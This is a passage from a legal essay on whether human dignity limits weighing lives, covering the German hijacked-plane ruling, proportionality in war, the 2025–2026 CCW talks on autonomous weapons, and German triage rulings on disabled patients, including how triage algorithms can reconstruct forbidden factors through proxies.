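Under IHL, the enemy may normally kill a conscript asleep in his barracks because he belongs to the armed forces, even though he is not threatening anyone at that moment. The German judges' reason for allowing the killing of hijackers does not apply to him, since he may have done nothing wrong and cannot avert the attack by stopping what he is doing. Birnbacher suggests that soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out, but a conscript may have had no choice. Applied strictly, the judges' reasoning would raise doubts about killing him by any means, even if a pilot rather than software made the decision.

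A civilian lives beside an ammunition depot, and the attacking army expects the explosion to kill him. He resembles the passengers in the 2006 case more than anyone else in wartime does. His death, like theirs, is not the purpose of the attack. If the army is practically certain that he will die, the reasoning in that case points towards a ban on the attack, again whether a person or a machine selects the depot.

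In all four cases, the result depends on whom the state knowingly kills and why. The closest the German aviation cases come to a rule about who decides is the requirement that the whole cabinet authorise a deployment of the armed forces, and that requirement comes from the article on disaster relief. A future court could extend the object formula to machines, perhaps starting from the dissent in the 1970 wiretapping case, where three judges objected to disposing of a person summarily by official order. But that would be a new rule about decision-makers, and the 2006 judgment does not imply it.

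### How IHL weighs civilian lives

The army's lawyers would judge the attack on the depot by a different standard. Under the proportionality rule in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must assess this beforehand, so an attack does not become unlawful merely because more people died than anyone could have expected.

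The proportionality rule in war is more permissive than the four-step constitutional test of the same name. It forbids only excessive harm, though an attacker must also take feasible precautions. The military advantage of an attack depends on the circumstances. Destroying a depot that will supply tomorrow's offensive may justify a risk to civilians that destroying a nearly empty one would not.

Sharkey reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguishes between an easy and a hard proportionality problem. Suppose a daytime attack on the depot would probably kill twelve civilians and a night attack two. If the military gain is the same, software can solve the easy problem by recommending the night attack. The hard problem is whether destroying the depot is worth two lives. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith.

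If a weapon had to decide alone how many civilian deaths an attack could justify, its designers would need to give it a rule, such as a maximum number for each type of target. That looks like exactly what the German judges refused to do with the passengers. But a general could set the same limits for human pilots. Experts whom Heyns cites propose leaving such judgements to commanders, at least at first, and using the machine only for other tasks. This might well produce better decisions, but people could still weigh lives.

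### Would a ban on weighing lives forbid war?

If a state may never knowingly kill innocent people to achieve another goal, it can hardly fight a war. Even an army defending its country against invasion has to attack targets near civilians, and it can foresee that some of those attacks will kill them. Supporters of the German doctrine could accept this conclusion and become pacifists, but most do not, so they need a reason why war is different.

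They could say that the absolute limit does not apply in war. The 2006 judgment left this possibility open, but Article 1 contains no exception for war. International human rights law offers a partial model. Its ban on arbitrary killing still applies in armed conflict, but Human Rights Watch explains that "arbitrary" then essentially means contrary to IHL. That works for the right to life, whose content can vary with the situation. The same approach is harder to apply to dignity while insisting that no circumstances can outweigh it.

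Another way to avoid this problem is to distinguish certain death from risk, much as the German judges did when they allowed the danger from falling debris to be weighed. On this view, an army may attack when a civilian might die, but not when one certainly will. That would permit many of the attacks that IHL allows, but not the one on the depot.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the same rule governs many attacks. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of killing one bystander. Each attack only risks a death, but the army should expect about ten deaths in total, and the probability that at least one bystander dies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon to accept that risk knows this in advance, as does a general who issues the same rule to pilots. If near-certainty about the whole campaign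 were enough to violate dignity, both of them, and almost every army, would be forbidden to act.

A government that wants to keep both the German doctrine and a right to self-defence therefore has to treat IHL as a special regime in which some weighing of innocent lives is lawful. Commanders weigh lives under that regime, so the government cannot object to an autonomous weapon just because its software does too. It has to argue that a human must do the weighing, and the 2006 judgment contains no such rule.

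## Has weapons law adopted the dignity argument?

No treaty in force requires, for the sake of dignity, that a human choose whom a weapon kills. Opponents of autonomous weapons look for such a rule in an old clause of the laws of war and in the right to life. They have also pressed states in Geneva for more than ten years to write a new one. Human rights bodies have come closest to adopting the dignity argument, but in non-binding documents.

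### The principles of humanity

In 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a statement to cover whatever the new rules left out. This Martens clause gives civilians and combatants some protection even where no treaty applies, under principles of international law that derive from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". Many later treaties repeat the clause, including the 1977 Additional Protocol I and, in its preamble, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that provides the framework for the Geneva talks.

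There is little doubt that the clause is law. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, treated it as part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a given treaty. The dispute is about what it requires. In a study of new military technology, the Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee (2025) reports an argument that autonomous weapons could violate the clause and that states should therefore ban them. It adds that opponents of a ban often see the clause as a basis for regulating weapons rather than prohibiting them, and that others question whether it has any legal value.

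To derive a dignity rule from the Martens Clause, a lawyer has to show that existing treaties leave a gap, that the principles of humanity include dignity, and that dignity requires a human to choose the target. Russia disputes the first step because it considers international humanitarian law (IHL) fully applicable to these weapons. One can answer that IHL regulates whom an army may attack but does not expressly settle whether a person must select the target. The second step is plausible. The third is the philosophical claim that critics of the dignity argument reject, and the clause gives no new reason to believe it.

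The nuclear weapons case also suggests that judges are reluctant to derive a ban from words as general as those of the Martens clause. The court affirmed the clause but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. Opponents of autonomous weapons can cite opinion polls because the clause refers to public conscience, but no treaty specifies how many people must object, or for how long, before their disapproval becomes a legal rule.

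### The right to life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary taking of life. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, interpreted the right to life as including an entitlement to enjoy "a life with dignity". The Committee also wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop or use such weapons unless it is clear that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

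That condition weakens the passage, because a government that could show compliance would be free to use the weapon even if the weapon lacked compassion. Since killing in accordance with IHL is generally not arbitrary, a state could argue that a weapon meets the condition if it attacks only lawful targets and causes no excessive harm to civilians. An opponent would have to identify another rule that the weapon breaks, and the comment does not describe dignity as such a rule.

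The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights went further in 2015. It supervises the African Charter, which, unlike the Covenant, gives everyone a general right to respect for their dignity. In its General Comment 3, on the right to life, the Commission interpreted the Charter as protecting a dignified life, not merely survival. It said any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to "meaningful human control". This requirement concerns who decides, and it would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. The Commission also set a separate condition about results, that armies should consider new weapons technologies only if the technologies better protect the right to life of the people affected.

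The treaties bind the states that joined them, but the two comments are expert interpretations of those treaties and are not binding in themselves. They still have some authority. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said it should give great weight to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations, though it was not obliged to follow them. A lawyer could cite either comment in court, but a government could contest it more easily than the text of a treaty.

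The Advisory Committee's study contains the clearest version of the dignity argument. The Committee, a group of experts who advise the UN's Human Rights Council, warned that new military technologies dehumanise the use of force and encourage a tendency to reduce human life to data. It cited Heyns and held that such dehumanisation conflicts with human dignity and the right to life. But it said a main challenge was determining whether international law requires human oversight of targeting, and how far such a requirement would go. It found general agreement that humans should keep control of autonomous weapons, but no specific international standards to ensure this. The study is advice to the Council and creates no obligations.

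### The December 2025 draft

Only states can turn this advice into a treaty, and they have tried mainly through the CCW. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days in all to formulate elements of a possible agreement. The group's mandate deliberately left open whether that agreement would be binding.

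By 18 December 2025 the group, known as the GGE on LAWS, had a detailed working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). Under this draft, states may not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to secure it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. A human should assess the legal obligations, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States should also restrict the weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter.

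The draft never uses the word "dignity". It does include the Martens clause, and one other passage leaves some room for a dignity argument by saying that the chain of command should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". A commander who believed that dignity requires a human to choose each target could have relied on that phrase. But the draft does not specify which ethical considerations matter, so another commander might have met this standard by trying to reduce civilian deaths.

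The draft also justifies human judgement and control differently from Heyns. It requires them so that the weapons comply with international law, in particular the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, on proportionality and on precautions. If software someday complied with those rules more reliably without a human, this justification would weaken or disappear. Heyns wanted the requirement to remain even then. Diplomats who agree that a human must stay in control may therefore disagree about whether the requirement is permanent or is needed only while machines are unreliable.

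### How the wording changed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms, but the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September after the chair proposed stopping the clock. By then the phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgement".

Delegates explained the purpose of the new word order in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel had objected that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring humans to control the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission or activate it. Singapore criticised a proposal that humans should be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because an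 air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, urged states to add the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". What control should cover matters more than this wording. Even the ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, told the delegates that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, only over its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. The ICRC presented this requirement as a consequence of existing rules, not as a new rule.

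A person can control a weapon's effects and still let software choose which individuals to attack. For example, an officer might send a weapon to a small area for twenty minutes, knowing that only enemy soldiers are there and able to predict the damage. The officer controls the effects fairly well but does not know which soldiers the weapon will select. Someone who thinks dignity requires a human to consider each person before killing them would still object.

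The revised text dropped the ethical considerations entirely. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. Panama publicly regretted the loss of the passage on ethics. The December draft had never mentioned dignity, but supporters of the dignity argument lost the phrase that came closest to it.

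| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control", to ensure compliance with international law | "Control and human judgement", still as a means of compliance |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command | Reference removed |
| Dignity | Not mentioned | Not among the elements the chair presented |
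| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages as well as in use | References removed |

The two accounts of the report differ on which law it covers, and the difference could matter for dignity. Human Rights Watch complains that the text now covers only IHL instead of all international law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair describes control and judgement as a means of complying with international law applicable in armed conflict. That wording can include human rights law, which continues to apply in war. Since the dignity argument relies on human rights law much more than on IHL, its supporters have reason to prefer the chair's description. Even then, they would have to derive the limit from a human rights treaty, because the report does not create that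 limit.

The United Nations transcript shows that, shortly before the adoption, Turkey accepted the references to control and human judgement only on the understanding that they set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control. Turkey added that formulations with "must" reflect obligations states already have, and that these bind states to different extents because Turkey and some others have not joined Additional Protocol I. Although one state's statement does not settle what the others meant, Turkey's makes it hard to claim that the consensus proves states have accepted a new duty. The ICRC's account of control over effects also counts against that claim.

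### A ban on targeting people

In August 2026 the ICRC had asked for stronger limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The first part of this ban closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC also wanted to restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, but the draft no longer included this limit.

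This ban would achieve much of what supporters of the dignity argument want, but the ICRC supported it for other reasons. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that armed groups or terrorists would acquire them, and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. The paper mentions ethical concerns in general terms but never mentions dignity.

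Most of these reasons depend on facts. If a weapon reliably recognised surrender, the first reason would be much weaker, though the danger of misuse and proliferation might remain or even grow. The ICRC's case is therefore easier to challenge in the long run than an absolute limit. But it has an advantage for diplomats, because a government can support the ban without taking a position on whether being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity.

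The ban also differs in scope from the dignity argument. It would protect the sleeping conscript from a weapon that searches for people, but not the civilian beside the ammunition depot, because there the weapon targets the depot. It would not cover decision-support systems that recommend people for attack either.

Human Rights Watch wanted a similar prohibition but was willing to leave it to the treaty negotiations. The restrictions it welcomed in the final report concern systems that cannot comply with existing law. They do not cover a weapon that can comply, even if it selects people as targets.

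### The Review Conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority but far from the consensus they needed. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had fundamentally changed the text at the last minute, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining issues. South Africa also wanted a clear negotiating mandate.

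Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It argued that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States praised the group's work on control and human judgement but wanted further discussion of how existing IHL rules apply. At the Review Conference in November, it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news site Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly led the campaign for a binding protocol. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

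Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the last night of the conference. Treaty supporters had already given up a clear commitment to a protocol when, at around 2 a.m. on 21 November, a new text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and presents the result as a failure, while Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended it as a significant step forward.

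The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the CCW's parties will decide only after the drafting ends. The mandate does not rule out a provision on dignity. But any state can veto such a provision, and the September report, which the experts are likely to build on, offers little basis for one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to begin treaty negotiations at once.

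Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did to conclude the 1997 landmine ban after the parties to that convention had failed to agree on a complete prohibition. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can stop it from supporting such a process, although its resolutions do not bind states. The same division appeared there in 2025, when the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before. The 2025 resolution concerned military AI in general, but the American objection that it risked leading towards global governance would also apply to the Assembly's separate resolutions on autonomous weapons.

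A treaty without the main military powers could still bind its members and put pressure on other states. Its dignity rule would not bind states that refused to join unless the rule later became customary international law. Even then, it might not bind states that had persistently objected while the custom was forming.

### Could a court enforce such a limit?

Even a court that treats dignity as absolute may be unable to apply it to a foreign army. On 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided a case about American drone strikes in Yemen. Two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in a strike in August 2012 argued that Germany had to do more to prevent unlawful strikes, because the United States used a satellite relay station at its air base in Ramstein, Germany, to send control signals to its drones. A higher administrative court in Münster partly agreed with them in 2019, but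 the Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020.

The Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. It accepted that Germany's duty to protect life can extend to foreigners abroad, but only if the danger is sufficiently connected to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating international rules that protect life. The judges found no such risk, so they did not decide whether the relay station created a sufficient connection. In assessing the risk, they gave weight to the German government's assessment of American practice, as long as its legal view was defensible.

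People operated these drones, so the judges did not have to rule on autonomous weapons. Suppose the United States let software choose the targets by the same criteria as before and routed the signals through Ramstein. Under the judges' second condition, a victim's relatives would have to show a risk of systematic violations of international law. It would not be enough to argue that Article 1 of the Basic Law forbids machines to choose human targets, even if German judges one day adopted that interpretation for the German state. As long as governments openly disagree about whether international law requires more than control over a weapon's effects, the German government could easily defend the view that it does not.

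The position would be different if Germany's own armed forces used the weapon. Article 1 binds them directly, and in a 2020 case about foreign surveillance the Constitutional Court held that basic rights also bind German authorities when they act abroad. The Court could therefore rule without a treaty, but it would have to decide how Article 1 applies in armed conflict, a question it left open in 2006. It would then have to extend the object formula, which it has applied to the choice of whom the state kills, to cover who or what makes that choice.

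A binding ban of the kind the ICRC proposes would help plaintiffs in the Ramstein situation more than a general reference to dignity. If the United States had accepted the ban and then repeatedly used a weapon with a target profile for people, that use could itself be a systematic violation of international law. The relatives would still need to show a sufficient connection to Germany, but they would not have to persuade the judges that death by machine violates dignity.

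## May a rule or an algorithm choose who gets the last intensive-care bed?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allows a rule to decide who gets the bed, but not every criterion is acceptable. In December 2021 it held that doctors may prefer the patient who is more likely to survive the current illness. It also warned that choosing the patient who would live longer afterwards puts disabled people at risk. It did not consider whether software may apply the permitted criterion.

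Triage differs from shooting down the hijacked plane in the 2006 judgment because in triage the state kills nobody. If two patients need the only free bed, the illness kills the one who does not get it, and leaving the bed empty would help neither. A state can refuse to shoot down a plane, but it cannot avoid choosing between patients in the same way, so the legal dispute is about how to choose.

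### A complaint about missing rules

Nine people with disabilities complained to the Court in June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions*. Parliament had passed many pandemic laws, but none covered how to allocate scarce intensive-care beds. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine. The complainants feared that doctors would treat their impairments as signs of a poor prognosis and pass them over.

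In July 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to issue an interim order because it saw no specific risk at that time that hospitals would run out of beds. But in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021), the court upheld the complaint of eight of the nine complainants and told parliament to act as soon as possible.

The legal basis was the second sentence of Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which says that nobody may be disadvantaged because of disability. The judges read it as both banning discrimination by the state and requiring the state to protect disabled people from discrimination by others, including doctors. They said this general duty to protect obliges parliament to act when disabled people face structural inequality, a danger to life, or targeted exclusion that amounts to an attack on human dignity.

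In the triage case the judges relied on the danger to life. The complainants had also argued that parliament's inaction might violate their dignity, but the judges based their finding against parliament only on the disability clause. It would therefore be wrong to cite the order as a case in which dignity required a triage law.

Expert bodies told the Court that medical staff often misjudge the quality of life of disabled people, have little time to decide and usually get no training on disability. The German Medical Association, which opposes unequal treatment of disabled patients, conceded that these complex decisions may involve "subjective elements". The judges concluded that the complainants faced a real risk from which they could not protect themselves.

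### Which chance of survival may count

DIVI recommended that doctors go by the prospects of treatment, meaning the likelihood that a patient will survive the acute episode if treated in intensive care. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this criterion, which concerns only whether the treatment is likely to work, because it does not involve "appraising the worth of a human life".

Long-term survival is different because a rule that favours patients with more years ahead of them would regularly give disabled people lower priority. Some disabilities shorten life, and people wrongly assume that others do. The judges added that such a rule would aim at "maximising human lifespans as such" and no longer at the patient's survival.

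The distinction also determines when doctors may consider a patient's other illnesses. They may take severe heart failure into account if it makes the patient less likely to survive pneumonia on a ventilator, but not if it would only shorten the patient's life years later. The judges found that DIVI's text had not made this clear enough. DIVI added to the confusion by calling shortened life expectancy a significant factor in a press release, although it stressed in a later one that only survival of the present episode mattered.

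The order treats scoring systems similarly. The judges did not object to scales as such, because a scale can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent. They were worried about the clinical frailty scale that DIVI referred to, which its designers had made for other purposes without taking disability into account. Many disabled people need help in daily life, so a doctor using the scale might rate them as frail even if they had a good chance of surviving the illness. For example, a wheelchair user with healthy lungs could score worse for needing help to get dressed.

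These passages matter for software because a triage program is in effect a scale with more inputs. The order does not support the view that scoring a patient is degrading in itself. It does require the score to measure the right thing, and the same would apply to a paper form.

### Where dignity comes in

Citing the 2006 aviation judgment, the judges wrote that respect for human dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but that parliament may still define criteria for allocating scarce life-saving resources as long as these comply with the constitution. They rejected the argument, made by some lawyers, that any statute on triage would be unconstitutional because the state would be deciding whose life to save.

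They did not explain in detail how a criterion can pick one patient over another without weighing their lives. The best available explanation is the one they gave for short-term survival, that comparing patients' chances does not mean comparing their worth. A doctor can give the bed to the patient with the better chance without thinking that this patient matters more, just as a lifeguard can swim to the nearer of two drowning people without thinking less of the other.

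This explanation has a weakness. A hospital that always follows the rule will save more people than one that does not, which is presumably why the rule exists, yet the judges in 2006 refused to let the number of lives count. The permitted criterion, however, considers only each patient's own chance of survival, so it does not let a hospital do whatever saves the most people. Suppose one patient has an 85 per cent chance of survival but needs as much nursing as two others who each have an 80 per cent chance. Treating the two would save 1.6 people on average, compared with 0.85 for treating the one, but the criterion still favours the first patient.

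The 2006 judgment also provides an argument against counting years of life. The judges held that life and dignity deserve the same protection however long a person has left. If that is true of passengers with minutes to live, it is hard to see why a patient with five years left should have a weaker claim than one with forty. A future court could use this argument to hold that a life-years rule violates dignity even when nobody involved is disabled. The 2021 order did not use the argument or reach that conclusion.

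### Two patients and one bed

Two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and both will die without it. With it, Patient A has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the present episode and would then live about 5 more years. Patient B has a 60 per cent chance and would then live about 40 more years.

Under the permitted criterion, only the first number counts, so A gets the bed. Someone who wants to gain as many years of life as possible would multiply the two numbers. That gives A 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 expected years and B 0.6 × 40 = 24, so B would get the bed.

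A third method would be to toss a coin. The differences are easier to see if a hospital faces the same choice 100 times.

| Method | Patients who survive, on average | Years of life gained, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of surviving the episode (A) | 70 | 350 |
| More expected years of life (B) | 60 | 2,400 |
| Coin toss | 65 | 1,375 |

If the hospital always chooses A, it saves ten more people than if it always chooses B, but it gives up 2,050 years of life. Many people will find that hard to accept, particularly if A is 85 and B is 40. They may believe that everyone should have a chance to reach old age before anyone gets extra years, and they can believe this without thinking that old people are worth less.

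Suppose instead that A and B are the same age and that A has only five years left because of a congenital muscle disease. Under the life-years method, A is now refused the bed because of a disability, although A is more likely to benefit from it. This was the judges' concern. A law could try to count years lost to age but not years lost to disability. A doctor would then have to estimate how long A would have lived without the disease and base a life-and-death decision on that hypothetical lifespan.

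The example also assumes that the doctors know the percentages. If their estimates could easily be wrong by ten points, the difference between 70 and 60 is a weak basis for choosing between the patients, and a strict ranking looks more precise than it is.

### Is the permitted criterion unfair too?

The example also supports an objection to the Court's reasoning. Suppose a disability has weakened B's lungs and lowered B's chance from 75 to 60 per cent. A would then get the bed under the permitted criterion, and B would lose it because of a disability after all.

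Huster (2021), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, calls this the central question of the case and complains that the judges never discussed it. They had held earlier in the order that the disability clause also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages disabled people. A rule based on survival chances tends to disadvantage people in poorer health, and disabled people are often among them. Yet the judges called the criterion unobjectionable without testing it.

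Huster is right about this gap. According to the order, the law may disadvantage someone because of a disability only if this is indispensable to address circumstances arising from the disability. The judges could have argued that selecting patients by their chances of survival passes this test, since an intensive-care bed exists to help people survive. They could also have said that B's lungs count in the same way as anyone else's. Both arguments are plausible, but the order contains neither.

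Some scholars, among them Bijan Fateh-Moghadam and Thomas Gutmann, who also defend dignity as an absolute prohibition, have argued that only random selection treats all patients equally. In the example, a lottery would save five fewer lives per 100 beds than the permitted criterion. Supporters would accept this because otherwise the patients with the worst chances would never get a bed when there are too few. Huster reports that some of the complainants celebrated the order in interviews as if it had made a lottery compulsory. In his view, they had misread it, and the real winners were the medical associations, since the Court had approved the criterion for which disability groups had attacked them.

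He also doubts that the order achieved much in practice. The remaining concern in the order was that doctors might apply a lawful criterion in a prejudiced way, and its main suggestions were joint decisions, documentation and training. The medical associations had already proposed all three. His criticism seems too harsh, because a statute protects patients more than a recommendation that doctors may ignore. But the criticism does show how little the order changed which factors may count in a decision.

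### The statute of 2022

Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection against Infection Act. The rules applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Library of Congress' *Germany*, a summary of the law and its fate, describes what they required:

- Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival.
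- They could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria.
- Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- Once a patient had a bed, doctors could not take it away to give it to someone else.

The first two rules limited what a decision could take into account. The third required two doctors to make it, so a program could not have replaced either of them, even if it had predicted survival perfectly. But this requirement did not follow from dignity. The 2021 order had mentioned decisions by several people as one option open to parliament, because a second opinion may catch a prejudice that the first doctor has not noticed.

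The fourth rule, a ban on what German lawyers call ex-post triage, was the most controversial. Suppose a patient who has been on a ventilator for two weeks now has a 10 per cent chance of survival, and a new patient arrives with an 80 per cent chance. The statute required doctors to keep treating the first patient, even though it would have required them to give the bed to the second if both had arrived at the same time.

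Supporters can defend the ban by distinguishing killing from letting die. A doctor who switches off a ventilator that still gives someone a chance ends a rescue already under way, which is more like shooting down the plane than refusing to admit a patient would be. Opponents can reply that both patients need the machine equally and that one merely fell ill sooner. The ban also gives an advantage to people who live near a hospital or have someone to call an ambulance.

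Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) objected that the ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. The objection is partly right, because patients rarely reach intensive care at the same minute, and whoever arrives first keeps the bed. But the other rules still matter in a severe wave, because several patients may be waiting when a bed becomes free, and doctors then have to choose between them.

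### Why the statute failed

Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. Two of them worked in emergency and intensive care in Bremerhaven, according to *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement by the Bremen medical association (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcoming the outcome.

The Court decided the case on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. It rejected the argument that the rules violated the doctors' freedom of conscience, because the doctors had described their work in general and not any specific treatment decision. It accepted their second argument, which relied on Article 12 of the Basic Law. That article protects the freedom to practise an occupation, which for a doctor includes choosing the appropriate treatment. A statute may restrict that freedom only if it complies with the whole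 constitution, and this one did not, because the federation had no power to pass it.

The federal parliament may legislate against infectious diseases, but the court reasoned that section 5c dealt with the consequences of the pandemic rather than fighting it, according to *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, a paper by an alliance of disability organisations. No other federal power covered the rules, so the matter belonged to the sixteen states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c incompatible with Article 12(1) and void. The Library of Congress explains that the law now treats it as if it had never been in force.

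In 2006 the judges had also found that the federation lacked the power to pass the shoot-down provision, but they went on to examine dignity. In 2025 they ruled only on the question of powers, so they did not decide whether parliament may forbid doctors to reallocate a bed, or whether it may exclude age as a criterion. Both sides can still claim that the constitution supports them on these questions.

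The order also did not give doctors a constitutional right to decide alone. A state with the necessary power could restrict their freedom for a good enough reason, such as protecting patients from discrimination. The Deutscher Behindertenrat argues that the freedom to practise an occupation must give way whenever it conflicts with the right to life or the ban on disability discrimination. This is too simple, because both sides in a triage dispute can invoke the right to life, but courts are unlikely to strike down a well-drafted law for restricting occupational freedom.

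### What the states have done since

The 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still exists, but since the annulment no federal statute has fulfilled it. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners asked the states to agree on uniform rules at once, because survival must not depend on where a person lives. With sixteen separate laws, a patient could have priority in one hospital and lose it after a transfer across a state border.

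Progress has been slow. In December 2025, Wahlen asked Berlin's government what the states had agreed on and when a draft would be ready, in a set of parliamentary questions titled *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025). The government wanted the same rules in all sixteen states and promised to help draft them, but it did not say what they would contain or give a date.

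Six months later the state health ministers met in Hanover. According to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), they agreed, with no votes against, that a statute is necessary to prevent discrimination and give doctors legal certainty. They did not agree on who should pass it, so they decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can act in a way that respects basic rights and the Court's case law, or whether a federal law is needed after all. The opinion should also identify the minimum that a law must regulate and propose wording.

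In April 2026, the Deutscher Behindertenrat called for keeping the ban on taking beds away from patients and for forbidding frailty scales altogether. It would allow triage only after an official finding that the health system has collapsed. It also wants hospitals to have special representatives who speak for disabled patients when doctors make triage decisions.

Its most far-reaching demand is that doctors should not rank patients by their chance of surviving with intensive care if each has a real chance. A and B would then have equal claims, because 70 and 60 per cent are both real chances. This would answer Huster's objection, at least for disabled patients who have a real chance of survival. It would also prevent doctors from giving weight to small and unreliable differences. But the paper does not explain how to choose between A and B, and the obvious methods are a lottery or the order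 of arrival. If states adopted this proposal, a prediction program would have much less to do, since it would only have to identify patients with no real chance.

### How a forbidden factor gets back in

A programmer can easily remove age and disability from a triage program's data, but it is much harder to stop the program from reconstructing them from the remaining data.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are disabled. Eighty of the disabled patients live in a care home, and so do 20 of the other 900. The program has no record of who is disabled, but it has learned to subtract ten points from anyone who lives in a care home. It penalises 80 per cent of the disabled patients and about 2 per cent of the rest. Statisticians would call care-home residence a proxy for disability, because it stands in for it. Removing it may not help much if the program also has data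 on how often someone uses patient transport or which medicines they take.

A proxy can be lawful under the German criterion. If people from care homes are less likely to survive this infection, perhaps because they were already weak when they caught it, the program is measuring something the Court permits. The penalty is wrong if it reflects something else, such as shorter life expectancy or an assumption about quality of life.

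The records may also bias the program's predictions. Imagine that doctors used to stop treating disabled patients after five days and everyone else after ten. More disabled patients would have died, and a program that learned from these deaths would predict a lower chance of survival for disabled patients. Its predictions would match the records very well but underestimate disabled patients' chance of survival if the hospital treated everyone for ten days. Comparing the predictions with the same records could not reveal this error.

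Programmers must also choose what the program predicts. If they train it on deaths within a year because data on them are easier to obtain than data on deaths from the acute episode, they move from the permitted criterion towards the one the Court warned against, even if every input is lawful.

### What happened with real scores

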